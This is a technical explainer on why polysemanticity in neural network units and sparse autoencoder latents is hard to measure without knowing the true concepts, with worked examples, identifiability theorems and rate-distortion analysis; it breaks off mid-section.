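# Measuring polysemanticity in real neural networks when the underlying concepts are unknown

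## What are polysemantic units and sparse autoencoders?

A unit in a neural network, such as a neuron, is polysemantic if it represents several unrelated concepts and monosemantic if it represents exactly one. The terms are used in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain a trained network by breaking its computation into parts that people can understand. Polysemantic units make this harder because knowing that a unit is active isn't enough to tell which of its concepts is present. It is hard to measure how polysemantic a unit in a real network is, because nobody has a list of the concepts the network uses.

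### Activations and concept directions

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers. That list, treated as a vector, is the layer's activation for that input, and each coordinate of the vector is a neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for layers where something in the architecture makes the coordinates special, usually a nonlinear function applied to each coordinate separately. Without such a function, one could rotate the vector and build the opposite rotation into the next layer's weights, and the network would behave identically. There would then be no more reason to assign a meaning to a coordinate than to any other direction.

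A concept is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that a text is in French. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has its own vector in the space of activations, the concept direction, and the network adds this vector to the activation whenever the concept is present, scaled by how strongly it is present. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write this as

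$$f(\ell) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i(\ell)\, a_i ,$$

where $f(\ell)$ is the activation for the text $\ell$, $z_i(\ell)$ is the strength of concept $i$ in that text, and $a_i$ is the concept's direction.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, the direction for "in French" is (0.8, 0.6), and the direction for "is a contract" is (−0.6, 0.8). A French letter in which the first concept has strength 2 gives the activation (1.6, 1.2). An English contract in which the second has strength 1 gives (−0.6, 0.8). A French contract with both concepts at those strengths gives the sum, (1.0, 2.0). Multiplying this activation by the "in French" direction coordinate by coordinate and adding the results recovers that concept's strength: 1.0 × 0.8 + 2.0 × 0.6 = 2. The same calculation with the "is a contract" direction gives 1. Both answers are exact because the two directions are at right angles. But the second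 neuron is positive for both French letters and English contracts, so someone who looked only at that neuron would call it polysemantic.

The hypothesis has considerable evidence, some of it old. In word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". It is less clear how far the pattern extends. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that networks represent all their concepts as directions, from a weak version, that they represent some concepts this way. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, but the strong version has counterexamples. Several language models place the days of the week around a circle, and numbers in addition problems along a spiral.

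In one case from the survey, researchers trained a network on the moves of the board game Othello, then tried to read the board from its activations with linear probes, which are linear functions fitted to detect one concept. Probes for "black" against "white" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99% in a middle layer. The network represented the board linearly, but the probes could read it accurately only when researchers chose the right concepts to look for.

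### The neuron for cats and cars

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier also called GoogLeNet. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes how to find what a neuron responds to by starting from random noise and adjusting the image step by step to increase the neuron's activity. One image may show only part of what the neuron responds to, so the method can also produce several images at once, with an added term that rewards differences between them. For most neurons in the article, these images show related things, such as different kinds of ball, but for unit 55 of layer mixed4e they show cats, foxes and car bodies.

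*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists the same neuron's triggers as cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues argue that the neuron isn't detecting something cats and cars share, such as a rounded outline, because the optimised images contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element that would explain all of them. Researchers reopened this reading of the classic neurons in 2026. Language models also have neurons with unrelated triggers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

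Calling a unit polysemantic requires judging that the inputs it responds to are unrelated. InceptionV1 also has a neuron that fires for dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. Olah and colleagues do not count this neuron as polysemantic, even though the two cases look different, because both are dog heads. A unit can also seem to respond to unrelated inputs until somebody finds what connects them. The same researchers were at first puzzled by neurons that respond to fine texture on one side of a patch and coarse texture on the other. They now think these neurons help to find the edges of objects in front of a blurred background. Whether an observer calls a unit polysemantic therefore depends partly on which concepts the observer already has.

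Polysemantic neurons make it hard to trace how neurons feed into each other. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections between meanings, which nobody can examine one at a time.

### Polysemanticity is not superposition

Superposition, the best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons, is the claim that a layer represents more concepts as directions than it has dimensions. If there are more concept directions than neurons, each direction cannot have its own neuron, so some neurons must take part in several. Polysemanticity is a property observed in individual units, though people often use the two terms interchangeably.

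The directions also cannot all be at right angles. If we add a third concept, "is a recipe", to the two-neuron example, with the direction (0, 1), an English text in which "is a recipe" has strength 1 gives a reading of 0.6 for "in French". This false reading is called interference. It does less harm when concepts are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because they are then rarely present together. Elhage and colleagues showed this in a small artificial network that had to represent five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rare, it represented more of them, with some interference.

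Garg and colleagues prove that if at most $k$ of $m$ concepts are present at once, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ neurons are enough to store all $m$ and let a linear probe read each one back to within a fixed error. For fixed $k$, the number of concepts can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons. This makes superposition possible on a large scale, but it does not show that any particular network uses it. Olah and colleagues found more direct evidence in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mainly detect dogs.

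A neuron can also be polysemantic with no superposition at all, in at least three ways:

- The concepts may be no more numerous than the neurons and at right angles to each other, but rotated away from the neurons. The French contract above is a case of this: two concepts, two neurons, no interference, and still a neuron that responds to both.
- The network may represent a concept in a nonlinear form, like the circle of weekdays, so that no single direction corresponds to it and each neuron picks up a bit of several values.
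- The network may have no concepts in the relevant sense, and instead store its training data in something like a binary code. Mathematicians have constructed such networks by hand. Ordinary training probably does not produce them in so pure a form.

Bricken and colleagues add an example that does not fit neatly under any of these. A model has a single neuron that either fires or does not, and four mutually exclusive, equally common concepts, A, B, C and D, each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The loss is therefore lower when the neuron is polysemantic. They had been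 trying to train language models without superposition, hoping that each neuron would represent a single concept, but arguments of this kind and their failed experiments persuaded them to abandon that approach.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers left the trained network unchanged and looked for better units in its activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active parts. If the linear representation hypothesis holds and few concepts are present at a time, each activation is a sum of a few concept directions. In that case, an SAE that finds a short sum for every activation may have found those directions.

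An SAE works in two steps. The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector (the bias), and passes the result through a function $\sigma$ that sets most entries to zero. The outcome is the code $z$. The decoder then multiplies the code by a second matrix and adds another bias, which gives the reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

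Each coordinate of the code is called a latent. Each latent has a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, called its atom, which is multiplied by the latent's value and added to the reconstruction. The SAE's width is its number of latents, which is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 16 million latents on GPT-4.

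Two choices of $\sigma$ are common. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. By itself this does not make the code sparse enough, so the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, includes a penalty on the sum of the latents' values:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily the loss penalises large or numerous latents. TopK, which Gao and colleagues favour, keeps the $k$ largest latents and sets the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so the loss is the first term alone. This also avoids a side effect of the penalty, which pulls every active latent towards zero. There are many other variants, and *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven architectures and training methods across more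 than 200 SAEs.

Two numbers describe how well an SAE works. The rate, $R$, is the average number of active latents per input, also called L0. The distortion, $D$, is the mean squared error of the reconstruction. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) takes these names from information theory. It describes a sender who transmits only the code and a receiver who reconstructs the activation from it. The rate measures the size of the message, and the distortion measures how much is lost.

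For the French contract with activation (1.0, 2.0), an SAE whose atoms are the two concept directions needs two active latents, with values 2 and 1, to reconstruct the activation exactly. If TopK allows only one active latent, it keeps the French latent, the reconstruction is (1.6, 1.2), and the squared error is 1.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce monosemantic units, and there is evidence of real progress towards them. Bricken and colleagues found a latent that responds to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which it was highly active. The neuron whose activity most closely followed the latent's responded to a mixture of non-English languages. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) made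 a broader comparison using autointerp, in which a language model describes what a unit responds to and the description is scored by how well it predicts the unit's activity on other text. Latents scored well above the raw coordinates of the activation and above random directions, though the advantage shrank in later layers and had almost vanished in the last. The highest-scoring of the paper's five sample latents still seems to respond to more than one concept, since its description covers the number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns.

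### Why researchers want a number

Training rewards an SAE for low error and few active latents, and it can achieve both without monosemantic latents. For example, an atom that points along (1.0, 2.0), a blend of "in French" and "is a contract", rebuilds the French contract with a single latent and no error. (When an SAE merges concepts that occur together because it has too few latents, researchers call it hedging.) Gao and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input, which could assign a latent to every possible activation and rebuild all of them perfectly without revealing anything about the network. The problem also arises in practice. In the comparison by Karvonen and colleagues, the Matryoshka SAE did slightly worse than its rivals on rate and distortion but clearly better on tests of whether it kept separate concepts apart, so anyone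 choosing by rate and distortion alone would have rejected it.

A measure of polysemanticity would help with that choice. It would also help determine whether SAEs are necessary, since if most neurons in a model are close to monosemantic, researchers can read them directly and avoid a second network and its reconstruction error. Finally, it would indicate how far to trust an interpretation. Bricken and colleagues mention that researchers could monitor a model for the activity of a particular latent. If the latent chosen to flag deception also fires for stage directions, some of the alarms will be false.

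Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their work but found none that was satisfactory. They first tried combining the total information in the code with the reconstruction error, but this did not match their own sense of which latents were interpretable. They then relied on a mix of manual inspection, counts of how often latents fire, the reconstruction error, and artificial data they had built from known concepts. The true concepts behind a language model's activations are unknown, so researchers rely on proxies. A proxy for polysemanticity is a score that should rise and fall with polysemanticity but can be computed without knowing the true concepts, using only what is available, such as the SAE, the activations, the text, and perhaps another model's descriptions.

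## Why can polysemanticity not be computed from activations?

Polysemanticity cannot be computed from activations because activations do not determine a network's concept directions, however many activations researchers collect. If researchers knew those directions, they could easily measure polysemanticity by comparing each atom with every concept and seeing how close the best match is. Mencattini and colleagues turn this comparison into an exact measure.

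### The exact measure

The measure starts from a model of how activations arise. There are $n$ concepts with directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and on any input each concept is either present or absent. The activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts that are present:

$$x = \sum_{\ell=1}^{n} c_\ell\, v_\ell , \qquad c_\ell \in \{0, 1\}.$$

This is the sum from the linear representation hypothesis with every strength equal to 0 or 1. The model also has a co-occurrence law, which gives the probability that each set of concepts is present together. The directions and the law jointly determine how often each activation occurs.

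For an SAE with atoms $d_1, \dots, d_m$, the exact measure is

$$P = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Bigl( 1 - \max_{\ell}\, \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell) \Bigr).$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Each atom's score is 1 minus its largest squared cosine with any concept, and $P$ is the average of these scores. The co-occurrence law does not appear in the formula, but anyone trying to infer the directions from the activations must also determine that law.

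An atom that points along a concept scores 0. An equal mix of $k$ concepts at right angles has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with each, so it scores $1 - 1/k$, which is 0.5 for two concepts and 0.75 for four. Unequal mixes score lower. The atom along (1.0, 2.0) that rebuilt the French contract is two parts "in French" to one part "is a contract". Its squared cosine with "in French" is 0.8, so it scores 0.2. The formula also works for neurons if one treats each neuron as the direction of its own coordinate. Both neurons in that example have squared cosines of 0.64 and 0.36 with the two concepts, so both score 0.36.

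$P$ leaves out several things one might want a measure of polysemanticity to capture. It does not penalize duplicate atoms, so an SAE whose atoms all point along "in French" scores a perfect 0 while missing every other concept. Mencattini and colleagues accept this because they want to measure polysemanticity separately from the SAE's overall quality. $P$ also does not depend on whether the mixed concepts are related. A blend of left-facing and right-facing dog heads scores the same as a blend of cats and cars, if all four are separate concepts on the list. An atom orthogonal to every concept gets the maximum score of 1, although it represents none of them.

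The formula depends only on an atom's direction, not on when its latent fires. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) use a larger SAE's atoms as the concepts and break down one latent's atom into 0.85 times "begins with ab" plus 0.36 times "begins with a". If those two directions are at right angles, the atom scores about 0.15. But the latent is active for 87% of the test inputs that begin with "ab" and almost none of those that begin with "ah", "ap" or "as", so someone looking only at its activations would call it monosemantic.

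Finally, adding concepts to the list can lower $P$ but never raise it, because each atom has more candidates for its best match. Adding the third concept from the earlier example, "is a recipe" with the direction (0, 1), lowers the second neuron's score from 0.36 to 0, even though the neuron still responds to French letters and to contracts exactly as before. A unit's score therefore depends heavily on which concepts are on the list.

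### Two accounts of the same activations

Suppose $v_1$ and $v_2$ are perpendicular vectors of equal length, and a layer produces only four activations: $v_1$ on 30% of inputs, $v_2$ on 30%, $v_1 + v_2$ on 10%, and zero on the remaining 30%.

Two concepts can describe these data: "in French" with direction $v_1$ and "is a contract" with direction $v_2$. Each is present alone on 30% of inputs, and both are present together on 10%. Three concepts that never occur together can also describe the data: "French but not a contract" with direction $v_1$ on 30% of inputs, "a contract but not French" with direction $v_2$ on 30%, and "French contract" with direction $v_1 + v_2$ on 10%. Both descriptions fit the model above and give every activation exactly the same probability.

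An SAE atom along $v_1 + v_2$ scores 0.5 under the two-concept account, because it is an equal mix of two concepts at right angles, but 0 under the three-concept account, because it points exactly along "French contract". A formula that computed $P$ from the SAE and the distribution of activations would have to return both values for the same input, so no such formula exists. More data would not help, because both accounts give exactly the same distribution.

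The accounts also differ in how often concepts occur together, which matters for any explanation of polysemanticity based on co-occurrence. In the account with two concepts, 10% of inputs contain both, while in the account with three, no input contains more than one.

The construction works for any list of concepts. We can count every set of concepts that occurs together as a single concept whose direction is the sum of its members' directions. The new concepts are mutually exclusive and produce the same activations as the original ones. Any atom that points along an activation the network produces is monosemantic with respect to the new concepts.

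Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, call two models "feature equivalent" if they give the same distribution of activations. They show that such models can still differ in which concept produces an activation, including when concepts produce activations partly at random. In their example, a layer has two possible activations, $u$ and $v$, each occurring half the time. In one model, concept $a$ is present on three quarters of inputs and produces $u$ two thirds of the time and $v$ otherwise, while concept $b$ is present on the rest and always produces $v$. An observer who sees $v$ therefore knows only that $a$ and $b$ are equally likely. In the other model, one concept always produces $u$ and another always produces $v$, so $v$ has a single meaning.

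### What could choose between the accounts?

The natural response is that one of the accounts is more sensible than the other. There are several principles for making that choice, but they do not agree:

| | Two concepts | Three exclusive concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of concepts | 2 | 3 |
| Average number present per input | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Most present at once | 2 | 1 |
| All directions at right angles | yes | no |
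| Score of the atom along $v_1 + v_2$ | 0.5 | 0 |

Sparsity, the principle behind SAEs, favours three concepts because fewer of them are present on an average input. It also rules out some stranger accounts of the same data. For example, an account with a "French contract" concept that is present on 70% of inputs, and two further concepts that subtract $v_1$ or $v_2$ from it, is ruled out because it needs 1.3 concepts per input. Peng and colleagues give a similar example, in which somebody with a very small vocabulary coins a word for a tree by a sidewalk and then needs another word for "no sidewalk" to describe a tree on its own. But if sparsity were the only principle, the best account would always have a separate concept for every activation, which is the useless extreme that Gao and colleagues warned about.

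We could choose the account with the fewest concepts, which here means two, but this assumes that the network uses the smallest set that fits. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) takes this approach in its theoretical result, which identifies the smallest such set when the number of concepts is unknown. A network might use a larger set. For example, if French contracts tend to contain a phrase that other French texts and other contracts lack, treating them as a separate category could help a language model predict that phrase.

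Requiring the directions to be at right angles also selects the two-concept account, since three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles. Mencattini and colleagues assume right angles in most of their theory. This assumption makes the analysis much easier, because the product of an activation with a concept's direction is then 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent. They describe it as a simplification, not a claim about real activations. It cannot hold in a layer with superposition.

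Reading the texts does not settle whether the activation $v_1 + v_2$ represents one concept or two either, because every text behind it is in French, is a contract, and is a French contract. The answer depends on what a concept is, and Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that the literature has no precise definition. They define a concept as a set of inputs. Under this definition, the inputs that activate a neuron always form a concept, though perhaps one that people have no word for, and a neuron is polysemantic only relative to a human vocabulary. If they are right, there may be no fact about the network alone that determines which account is correct.

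One could look beyond the activations at how later layers use them. If a later layer's response to $v_1 + v_2$ differs from the sum of its responses to $v_1$ and $v_2$, this is some evidence that the network treats French contracts as special. But the same difference would appear if the earlier layer had two concepts and the later layer combined them into a third.

### When is the list of concepts unique?

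The example is unusually ambiguous because every concept has a fixed strength. If "in French" and "is a contract" varied in strength independently, the activations of French contracts would fill the whole region between $v_1$ and $v_2$, and an account with mutually exclusive concepts would need a new concept for every ratio of the two strengths. This kind of variation lets mathematicians prove that a list of concepts is unique.

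The proofs come from dictionary learning, the general problem of writing data as sums of a few unknown directions. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) covers data built from $m$ directions, with at most $k$ of them in each data point. It proves that any list of $m$ directions that rebuilds all the data exactly, using at most $k$ per data point, matches the original list up to order and scaling if two conditions hold. First, the original directions must satisfy the spark condition, which means that two different codes (lists of coefficients) with at most $k$ nonzero entries never produce the same data point. Second, the data must contain enough varied points from every possible set of $k$ directions.

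The case $k = 1$ shows why. Each data point is then a multiple of a single direction, so any rival list must contain a direction parallel to that point. Two data points that are not parallel need different directions in the rival list. If the data include one point for each of the $m$ original directions, these points account for all $m$ directions in the rival list, so the two lists match.

The theorem gives a unique answer only after somebody has chosen $m$ and $k$, and the two accounts of the French contracts example differ in that choice. With $m = 3$ and $k = 1$, the three nonzero activations satisfy every condition, and the unique answer is the list of three exclusive concepts. With $m = 2$ and $k = 2$, the theorem does not apply, because it requires $k < m$. Any two non-parallel directions in the plane can then rebuild the data if strengths can take any value.

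The conditions on the data are also hard to meet. Hillar and Sommer show that $k + 1$ random points from each possible set of $k$ directions are enough. For 100 concepts with three present at a time, that is about 650,000 points. For 4,096 concepts with 32 present at a time, matching one of the SAEs Peng and colleagues trained, there are about $10^{80}$ possible sets. This bound is probably far higher than necessary, since experiments succeed with less data, but real text seems very unlikely to contain every combination of concepts.

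Even where a unique answer exists, training may not find it. The theorem assumes a perfect reconstruction, and Hillar and Sommer leave open when a learning algorithm will reach one. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that it is poorly understood whether the atoms SAEs learn satisfy conditions like the theorem's, and that an SAE's simple encoder is probably not expressive enough to find the codes the theory is about.

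Peng and colleagues prove a stronger result that does not fix the number of concepts in advance. They assume that some list of $M$ concepts, with at most $K$ present at once, reconstructs every activation exactly, and that the concepts' directions satisfy a somewhat stronger version of the spark condition. They also assume that, for every set of $K$ concepts, the observed combinations of strengths are too varied to fit into finitely many lower-dimensional subspaces. Under these assumptions, no other list of the same kind can reconstruct the activations with fewer than $K$ concepts at a time, and any list with fewer than $M$ concepts must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them at once.

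In the French contracts example, the three exclusive concepts meet the richness condition with $K = 1$. The two-concept account uses one fewer concept but sometimes needs two at once, as the theorem requires. By this standard, "French contract" is a basic concept and the atom along $v_1 + v_2$ is monosemantic, whereas the rule of fewest concepts gives the opposite result. If two concepts always occur together in the same proportions, we cannot separate them with any theory, because the activations contain only their sum.

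A related problem is disentanglement, which means learning a representation in which each coordinate follows one underlying factor of the data, such as an object's position. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can do this from unlabelled data without further assumptions. If the factors are independent and vary continuously, one can always transform them so that every new factor depends on every old one but the new factors have exactly the same distribution. For example, pairs of independent, normally distributed numbers with equal spread form a round cloud when plotted as points. After a rotation by 45 degrees the cloud looks the same, although each new coordinate is a mix of both old ones. As *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020)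 emphasises, the impossibility result holds even with infinite data.

The theorem does not apply directly to SAEs, because its proof needs continuous distributions and a sparse concept's strength is exactly zero on most inputs. Many points therefore lie exactly on the axes, so the cloud is no longer round, and a rotation would move those points off the axes. The theorem also lets the factors produce the data in any way, whereas the linear representation hypothesis requires a weighted sum. Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that a method could exploit. They show that some assumption is necessary, and Hillar and Sommer show that sparsity can be enough when the other conditions hold.

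Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven datasets with known factors. The random seed and training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to identify good models without labels for those factors. Researchers choosing between SAEs for a language model face the same problem because they have no labels.

### How far trained autoencoders agree

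If activations determined the list of concepts in practice, SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same atoms. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that set the initial weights. They then paired the latents one to one across the two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity between partners, once using the encoder weights and once using the atoms. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

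Only 42% of the latents were shared, and the share fell to 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the larger model Llama 3 8B. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The criterion is also not especially strict, because if an atom's partner were the true concept, a cosine of 0.7 between them would still give the atom a score of 0.51.

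Many of the unshared latents have descriptions that predict their activity well, so they are not simply failures of training. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to single characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

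That conclusion may be too strong. The loss function of an SAE has many local optima, so separate runs could each find a different part of one true list. Agreement also depends on the SAE's design and training. It rose with longer training, fell with more latents, and was higher for SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

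Peng and colleagues make the best case for a true list of concepts. They proved that, under suitable conditions, as SAEs grow, they should recover more of the concepts, starting with the most common. They also trained SAEs of nine sizes on each of two models that turn text into vectors. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match, with a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. This is compatible with Paulo and Belrose's low figures, because a large SAE can contain a smaller one's common concepts and still use most of its latents for rare ones that vary from run to run. However, an atom that persists across sizes may not be a single concept. If the network produced $v_1 + v_2$ often enough, an atom in that direction could persist too.

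### Apparent meaning depends on the dataset

The choice of inputs also affects what a unit appears to stand for. In the example with two neurons, the second neuron is positive for French texts and for contracts. A researcher would think it was monosemantic after testing it only on letters in various languages, where it would look like a French detector, or only on English documents, where it would look like a contract detector.

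Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, a language model from 2018. For each coordinate they studied in its final layer, they looked at the ten sentences with the highest values in each of four datasets. For coordinate 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of coats and briefcases. Across 25 coordinates, they counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per coordinate.

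Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to the geometry of the activations. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, and neighbouring sentences tend to be similar, so the extreme sentences in any direction will usually have something in common. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of top sentences for random directions, 80% of those for coordinates, and 14% of sets of random sentences. Since patterns were about as common for random directions as for coordinates, they do not show that a coordinate stands for 2.5 concepts, or even for one. BERT is an old model and the experiment was small, but the problem is general because no dataset contains every kind of input.

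SAEs seem to be less sensitive to the dataset, but they still depend on it. When Peng and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs on different collections of text, between 26% and 59% of the atoms in one SAE had a match in the other. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which data vary most, the figure was at most 15%.

### Using an autoencoder's atoms as the concepts

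The exact measure cannot replace proxies if the missing list of concepts comes from the SAE under test. Every atom has a cosine of 1 with itself, so $P$ is 0 for any SAE, including one with random weights.

Taking the list from a different SAE avoids that problem, but the result then depends on how the experimenter built that SAE, such as its width and how many latents may be active at once. On the French contract data, an SAE with three latents, one active at a time, can reconstruct every activation with atoms along $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_1 + v_2$. An SAE with two latents, both of which may be active, can also do so with atoms along $v_1$ and $v_2$ alone. An atom along $v_1 + v_2$ scores 0 against the atoms of the wider SAE and 0.5 against those of the narrower one.

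Peng and colleagues make this kind of comparison between an SAE with 4,096 latents and one with 131,072. One latent in the smaller SAE responds to the word "transform", the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers and sequences of geometric transformations. Peng and colleagues treat the larger SAE's atoms as "proxy atoms" and write this latent's atom as a sum of several of them, including separate ones for the franchise and the electrical devices. The examples make a convincing case that the latent is polysemantic, because a person can see that toy robots and electrical equipment are unrelated. But the calculation shows only that the larger SAE has separate atoms for them, and it would look the same if the larger SAE had split a single concept into pieces.

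## How does co-occurrence make an autoencoder polysemantic?

An SAE can reconstruct two concepts with a single latent if the latent's atom blends them, as with the French contract. If the SAE has too few latents, or can activate too few at once, blending may give a lower error than separate atoms. Whether it does depends on the co-occurrence law, so the law strongly affects which atoms training produces, and therefore the value of the exact measure $P$. Nobody can observe the law in a real network, so nobody can predict which concepts an SAE will blend.

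### Counting the error

Suppose for now that we know the true concepts. Mencattini and colleagues make three main simplifying assumptions:

- The concept directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.
- The encoder and decoder have no biases.
- Each atom is a sum of concept directions with weights of 0 or 1, and the reconstruction contains each concept either fully or not at all.

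They also give monosemantic SAEs the same weights in the encoder and decoder, and prove that this costs nothing under the other assumptions.

The reconstruction error is then a matter of counting. Let $S$ be the set of concepts present in an input and $\hat S$ the set that the SAE writes into its reconstruction. Because the directions are at right angles, the squared error is a sum of separate errors, one for each concept. A concept contributes 0 if the SAE gets it right and 1 if the SAE omits it or wrongly includes it. The distortion is the average number of such mistakes:

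$$D = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,|S| + |\hat S| - 2\,|S \cap \hat S|\,\bigr].$$

The first two terms count the concepts present and the concepts written. The last term removes the concepts in both sets, which the first two terms count twice.

### Three concepts and two latents

Suppose a network has three concepts, "in French", "is a contract" and "is a recipe", and we train an SAE with only two latents, both of which may be active at once. Of the inputs, 30% are French contracts, 10% are other French texts, 10% are contracts in other languages, 30% are recipes in other languages, and 20% contain none of the three concepts.

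A monosemantic SAE has to leave out one concept. The best choice is recipes, which are the rarest at 30%, against 40% for each of the others. This gives $D = 0.3$. The French and contract latents are each active on 40% of inputs, so $R = 0.8$, with French contracts counted twice.

Now suppose one atom is the sum of "in French" and "is a contract", and its latent is active only when both are present. The other atom is "is a recipe". This SAE rebuilds French contracts and recipes exactly. It misses the other French texts and the other contracts, so $D = 0.2$, and its rate is only 0.6. The joint atom scores 0.5 for polysemanticity and the recipe atom scores 0, so $P = 0.25$. The polysemantic SAE is better on both quantities researchers usually report.

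The result reverses if French contracts are rare, for example 5% of inputs, with 20% other French texts, 20% other contracts and 30% recipes as before. A monosemantic SAE can omit either "in French" or "is a contract", each present on 25% of inputs, for a distortion of 0.25. The SAE with the joint atom now misses 40% of inputs, so its distortion is 0.4.

The same rule explains both results. With separate atoms, the distortion is the probability of the rarest concept. With a joint atom, it is the probability that exactly one of the two merged concepts is present. Merging lowers the distortion when the second probability is smaller.

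A tighter limit on active latents increases the advantage of merging. If only one latent may be active in the first example, the best monosemantic SAE must omit half of every French contract. Its distortion rises to 0.4, while the merged SAE's distortion stays at 0.2.

### What separate atoms cost

For monosemantic SAEs there is an exact relation between rate and distortion. Each active latent writes one concept, so every concept present in an input adds either 1 to the number of active latents or 1 to the error. Averaging over inputs gives

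$$R + D = \mathbb{E}\,|S| ,$$

where the right-hand side is the mean number of concepts present. This holds as long as the SAE does not write absent concepts or write the same concept twice, and an SAE that did either could drop the extra latents without increasing its error. In the first example the mean is 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.1, which matches 0.8 + 0.3. The SAE with the joint atom has a total of only 0.8, because one active latent removes two units of error whenever it fires.

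By the same identity, a monosemantic SAE needs a rate of at least 1.1 − 0.2 = 0.9 to match the merged SAE's distortion of 0.2. This is 50% more than the merged SAE's rate of 0.6. A monosemantic SAE with two latents cannot reach that distortion however high its rate, because it must omit a concept that is present on at least 30% of inputs.

Mencattini and colleagues tested the tradeoff by training TopK SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, varying the strength of a penalty on polysemanticity. At a given rate limit, lower polysemanticity came with higher distortion. Their general theorem shows that the best possible SAEs must have this tradeoff. Twenty directions cannot all be at right angles in six dimensions, so the tradeoff does not depend on the first assumption.

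### Joint occurrence or correlation?

Two concepts are correlated if the presence of one changes the probability of the other. Earlier work attributed hedging to correlation, but Mencattini and colleagues argue that it depends on how often the concepts occur together, whether or not they are correlated. Two cases show that this is right under their assumptions.

Suppose three independent concepts have probabilities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. No pair is correlated, but the first two occur together on 64% of inputs because both are common. Exactly one of those two is present on 32% of inputs. An SAE with two latents therefore has a distortion of 0.32 if it merges the first two concepts into one latent and uses the other for the third, compared with 0.5 if it gives the first two separate latents and omits the third.

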